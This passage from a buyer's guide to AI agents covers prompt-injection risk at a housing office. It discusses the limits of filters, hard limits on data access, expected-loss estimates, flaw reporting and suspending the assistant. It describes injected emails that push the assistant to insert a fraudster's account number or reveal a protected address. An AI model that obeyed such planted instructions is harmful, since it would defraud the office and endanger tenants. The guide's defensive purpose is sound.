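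Filters that look for suspicious wording are not enough on their own, because attackers can rephrase. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences that researchers tested. How well a defence works also depends on the model it protects. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested attacks written in the style of ordinary business documents. Paraphrasing a document before the agent read it worked better than Meta's filter Llama Guard 4 on three model families. A defence that halved the attacks' success rate on Claude Haiku could have no effect on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The samples were modest, with 90 trials per setting and 45 for Llama Guard.

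An output filter is more dependable when it checks a fact instead of judging the wording. The fraudster in the housing office's threat model wants a draft to contain his account number. Ordinary software can reject every draft with an account number other than the office's own, however persuasive the email was. It can also remove web addresses and block any draft containing someone else's case number. Such a filter would miss a number written out in words, so the office should include disguised numbers in its tests.

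### Deciding how much risk to accept

After adding controls, the office still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth the benefit. A simple estimate of the yearly cost is:

expected loss = hostile attempts × success rate × harm per success

Suppose the office expects 500 hostile emails a year, of which 4% succeed, and each success costs €2,000 in staff time and compensation. The expected annual loss is 500 × 0.04 × €2,000 = €40,000. The office considers a filter that stops half of the successful attacks and costs €3,000 a year. It also considers limiting the assistant to the sender's own file, which costs €9,000 in extra manual work. With this limit, a successful attack causes only a misleading draft, which costs €200 to correct, though the model is just as easy to fool.

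| Controls | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected loss | Cost of controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | €2,000 | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| Filter | 2% | €2,000 | €20,000 | €3,000 | €23,000 |
| Access limit | 4% | €200 | €4,000 | €9,000 | €13,000 |
| Both | 2% | €200 | €2,000 | €12,000 | €14,000 |

With these invented figures, the access limit is the best choice, and adding the filter costs slightly more than it saves. The limit is also less sensitive to errors in the estimate, because it reduces the harm by 90% whatever the success rate. The office should repeat the calculation with the upper bound of its measured success rate and with several times as many attempts, because it can only guess how many attackers will try.

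Expected loss is a poor guide to catastrophic harm. Suppose a violent former partner tries once a year to find a tenant's new address, with a 0.1% chance of success, and the office values the harm at €5 million. The expected loss is €5,000 a year. If keeping the address out of the assistant's reach costs €9,000, an office that compares only these two figures would accept the risk. But nobody can compensate a tenant who is killed, and the office would save money by leaving the tenant in danger. The 0.1% figure would also be hard to establish by testing.

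For such harm, the office should set a limit that holds even if every attack succeeds. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. The office can decide that that effect must never include disclosing a protected address. It would move those addresses to a system that the assistant's account cannot open, remove them from old notes and emails, and have staff answer those tenants themselves. It can then plant an invented protected address and check that the assistant cannot retrieve it.

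If the product cannot work within that limit, the office should decline it or buy something less capable, such as a tool that only sorts incoming mail. If the limit holds, the office can use the expected loss to decide about the smaller risks.

### Reporting a flaw to the vendor

A buyer that finds a flaw may have trouble reporting it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only 3 accepted reports about them, compared with 10 of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection and all 9 that mentioned unauthorised access to data. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session.

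The housing office should therefore begin its report with the effect of the attack. "A stranger's email makes the assistant disclose another tenant's record" is more likely to qualify than "we jailbroke your model". Five vendors excluded problems that testers could not reproduce, so the report should state how often the attack worked, for instance in 12 of 300 attempts. It should also include the test dates, model version, settings, attack text and log of tool calls. The tests should use invented tenants. If another company supplies the underlying model, the office should ask the seller to forward the report to that company.

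Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mention AI vulnerabilities gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the others. Some promised a response within 90 days, while others said only "as soon as possible". The policies don't show how long repairs actually take, which in public cases ranges from half an hour to several months. The office can ask for an acknowledgement within a week and a date for a fix or workaround within a month, preferably in the contract.

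A buyer should not assume that a flaw will stay secret until it is fixed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it before him within six weeks. AI tools make it easier for many people to find the same flaw, including some who will not report it. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* gives VulnCheck's figures for software flaws exploited in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 23% of them on or before the day the flaw became public, and the median delay was 80 days. Both articles concern software in general, and most reported flaws never lead to an attack.

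### When to suspend use

The office should decide in advance under what conditions it would switch the assistant off, because staff who depend on the assistant will be reluctant to switch it off under pressure.

| What the office learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| A test gets past a hard limit, for instance by retrieving a protected address | Suspends the assistant at once, even if no real attack is known |
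| Logs suggest that a real attack has succeeded | Suspends it, revokes its access, saves the logs and checks whom the attack affected |
| A new attack works, but the access limits contain the harm | Reports it, updates the expected loss and continues if that is still acceptable |
| The vendor misses the agreed date for a fix | Removes the affected function, or ends the contract if the rest is not worth keeping |

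Logs can help a buyer notice an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of refused tool calls may mean that someone is still working on one. An assistant that suddenly tries to open files unrelated to the sender is worth investigating, even if the case system refuses every request.

Suspending the assistant takes more than closing the chat window or disabling a mailbox. According to OpenAI's guide, suspension should stop the issue of new credentials, end the affected tasks and sessions, and cancel access in every connected system. The office should then check that the old credentials no longer work, since the stolen token at Cline still did. It also needs enough staff to answer tenants without the assistant, or it will be tempted to restart the assistant too soon.

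Before switching the system back on, the office should rerun the attack that caused the suspension and try variations of it, because the vendor may have blocked only the reported wording. The office can restore drafting from published policies first, and restore access to case files only after those tests.
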